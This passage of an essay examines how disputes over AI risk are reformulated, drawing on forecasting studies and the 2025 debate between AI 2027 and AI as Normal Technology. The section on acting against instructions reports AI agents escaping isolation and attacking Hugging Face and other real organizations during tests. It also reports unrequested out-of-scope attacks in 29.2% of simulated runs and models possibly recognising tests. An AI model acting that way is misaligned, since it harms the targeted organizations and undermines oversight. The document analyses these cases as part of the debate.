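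Participants who had read about existential risks thought AI more capable of causing such catastrophes, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently worry less about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than existential ones. The only result that supported the critics came from the second experiment, in which the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose slightly, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

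The experiments are good evidence about newspaper readers just after they have seen headlines. They provide little evidence about whether governments and foundations move money from one problem to the other, which was a large part of the complaint. Some critics also said that talk of extinction serves technology companies' interests, and they could accept every result of the experiments and still believe that.

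Of the reformulations of this dispute, the one that evidence can best answer keeps the least of what people were arguing about. Prunkl and Whittlestone propose four choices that keep more of it, but they acknowledge that their scheme cannot capture the deeper reasons for people's priorities. A clearer vocabulary makes it easier to see that some researchers think they should help people alive today first, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

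### Whether or when

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The other eleven were concerned about AI and knew the subject well. In the institute's larger tournament the year before, superforecasters and experts had hardly changed each other's views, and some readers had suspected that the two sides had not talked enough or had not understood each other.

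Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe how they tried to rule this out. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs, one from each group, to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. For this study, a catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These were the median answers:

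| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

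The first two rows show how little the groups converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the discussions. Each group could summarize the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to shrink a typical gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

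Part of the reason is that a person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose forecast is now 0.1 percent can therefore expect at most a one in ten chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, because that chance alone brings the average to 0.1 percent. People with very low forecasts have to expect that almost no single event will change their forecasts much.

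The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years, which suggests that part of their disagreement was about timing. Both expected very capable AI by 2100, but the skeptics thought that the world changes slowly and that AI would take centuries longer to dominate it. The long-range question also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population or a severe drop in human well-being as well as extinction. Because Rosenberg and colleagues changed both the period and the range of outcomes, the two figures can't show how much of the agreement came from each change.

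Opponents who work together seldom convert each other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and about 41 percent said the answer was complicated. Some in the last group said that each theory had evolved, or that they now knew when each side's intuition holds.

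Two widely read publications of April 2025 set off a similar dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors on *AI 2027* expected AI to transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that it would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, members of both sides spent two days at a workshop trying to find something they strongly disagreed about in the near term, and were surprised that they could not.

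*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology before such systems exist. Even Narayanan and Kapoor agree that things would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The dispute therefore becomes largely about whether and when it will arrive. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developing strong AGI would need long experience in the real world, which limits the speed of development, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

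The statement is well worded, since each side edited it until satisfied, and it records what they still dispute. But their agreement about the next few years makes the dispute harder to settle, because neither side can gain much support from events that both expected. Both thought it possible that AI would match the best people on most existing tests, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, so GPT-6 Astra's high score on that test favors neither side.

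Their other writings are less conciliatory. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their own essay, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find and another on the difficulty of understanding one worldview while committed to another. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Two of these are that society can set some risks apart as "speculative" and give them low priority, and that it should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. A better forecast of strong AGI would help people decide which dangers deserve attention now, but it would not settle the question, because they also disagree about how much proof of a danger to demand before acting.

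### Acting against instructions

The oldest argument that AI systems might disobey people is theoretical. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable AI might seek resources and avoid being switched off. In Bostrom's example, an AI meant to make paperclips eliminates humanity because people might stop it. The skeptics in the forecasting project were mostly unmoved by such reasoning and said they would give more weight to dangerous behavior in the real world.

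By 2026, people arguing about AI risk had some incidents to consider. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests with faulty settings.

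After these reports it was hard to maintain that AI systems would only ever do what their developers had authorized, and the argument moved to why the systems had done otherwise. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying more to find out how the test's scoring worked than to steal the answers. Someone worried about AI can say that the theory predicts this, because the agents ignored a boundary between them and a goal. A skeptic can say that the developers gave the agents a goal, rewarded success and failed to contain them, and that better engineering might fix the problem. Both descriptions fit the events, but they lead to different research.

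The second question is how often models overstep. The Next Web reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison suggests that the more capable model was more likely to overstep, but neither figure measures how often people using these models for ordinary work will encounter such behavior. As in the relative frequency disputes in biology, both sides can agree that something happens and still lack a fair sample for estimating how often.

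A single rate of disobedience also doesn't show how serious each case was. An agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone and an agent that attacks a company have both disobeyed, but counting them equally would mislead anyone deciding what to allow agents to do. The developers' reports help because they record what happened to real organizations. But companies investigating their own models decide much of what outsiders learn, which makes METR's separate investigation especially valuable.

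Few people now reject the new wording. The joint statement of November 2025 had already said that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, meaning they would not reliably act as people intend, often in ways that tests would miss. Both sides wanted people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and not to give AI control of critical systems. Kapoor and Narayanan were more confident that these precautions could manage the danger, while *AI 2027* predicted that they would fail as AI became superhuman.

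Questions about cause, frequency and harm concern present systems, while the people who first raised the alarm worried mostly about far more capable ones. If a future model oversteps in fewer tests, developers may have solved the problem, or the model may have become better at recognizing tests. The concerned participants wanted to know which, and they could not tell from a falling rate alone.

The incidents did not clearly settle the question about METR that the forecasters had chosen in 2023, either, because an AI that breaks into a company has not necessarily copied itself, acquired resources and avoided shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated some of this trouble. They noted that if an AI met the conditions of such a question, people who already feared AI might picture it defying a powerful government, while skeptics might picture a harmless case that only technically met the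 definition.

### Reasons to expect new questions instead of verdicts

Disputes about AI risk are likely to be reformulated, partly because their terms are vague, as the arguments over AGI have shown. A forecast of "catastrophe" may change greatly depending on whether the word covers a halving of the population. The disputes also combine questions that have separate answers. For example, AI research might accelerate without any one company taking over, and AI systems might disobey often without doing much damage. Separating these questions lets researchers answer the ones for which they have evidence.

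People with different values can also agree on a measurement. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and someone who cares equally about distant generations can both accept that a model attacks forbidden targets in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. They may even agree on policy. One skeptic in the forecasting project thought a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. The joint statement shows broader agreement on policy, since both sides wanted independent audits, whistleblower protection and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies are doing.

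There is a further reason, which applies to the original question about catastrophe. Suppose that an observer in 2023 considered the concerned group's 20 percent and the skeptics' 0.12 percent equally credible. If humanity reaches 2100 without such a catastrophe, the observer will have seen something that the first forecast gave an 80 percent chance and the second a 99.88 percent chance. The observer's confidence in the skeptics should rise only from 50 percent to

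99.88 / (99.88 + 80) ≈ 56 percent.

Even seventy-seven years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the side that thinks the risk is low, if the observer learned nothing else in the meantime. A catastrophe would be overwhelming evidence for the other side, but there might be nobody left to be persuaded by it. People who want useful evidence sooner have to ask about intermediate events.

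### Reasons to expect some verdicts

Many claims about AI have dates attached, unlike the question of whether physicists should believe in the ether, so they can be publicly proved wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, though the experts' was closer. By contrast, when *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, and by November all three had moved later. If the 2030s pass with only gradual change, its authors will have a hard time explaining it.

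A forecast isn't refuted when its median date passes without the predicted event, because the forecaster put half of the probability after that date. But forecasters who give their full range of dates can steadily lose credibility as the years pass without the event, which is closer to a resolution than most of the historical disputes came.

Events can settle some questions. People could argue about whether an AI system would attack a real organization without permission until one did in 2026, and now they can argue only about what followed from it. The takeoff dispute could be settled in a similar way. If companies published the measurements that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, and each new point of capability kept raising research productivity by well over 15 percent, anyone who had denied that AI could sustain its own acceleration would have to find a fault in the model or concede.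 Answering the reformulated question would then answer much of the original one.

AI disputes also can't be left to fade as easily as disputes about mutations or wavefunctions. Biologists could leave the share of adaptive mutations unsettled for decades with little harm to anyone, but governments have to decide what companies may release, and waiting is itself a decision. They may end up closing a dispute in McMullin's sense, by law, while the scientific question stays open. Loss of interest would then be more dangerous than in the historical cases, because a rule could stay in force after the people able to judge whether it still made sense had stopped paying attention.

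### Disagreements about values

A new wording can make a disagreement about values look like a technical one. Suppose two people agree that an AI agent exceeds its instructions once in every 10,000 tasks, and that one such case in a thousand causes serious harm. An agent doing a hundred million tasks a year would then cause ten serious harms a year. One person thinks this is acceptable because the agent also does a lot of good. The other objects that the people harmed did not agree to bear the risk. Better measurements might change the estimate to eight or fifteen, but they would not address this disagreement.

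The same can happen with the word "speculative". It may describe how much evidence there is for a danger, which researchers can investigate, or express the view that people should not spend money on dangers without more evidence. The AI Futures Project and *AI as Normal Technology* could agree completely on the evidence and still disagree about the spending. Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinction between certainty and extremity helps separate the two meanings, provided each side also says how it would trade certainty against extremity.

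Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how each possible event would change their forecasts. It would be just as useful to ask beforehand what they would want governments or companies to do in response. If two people expect the same evidence to change their forecasts by the same amount but would still choose different policies, more evidence of that kind is unlikely to end their argument.
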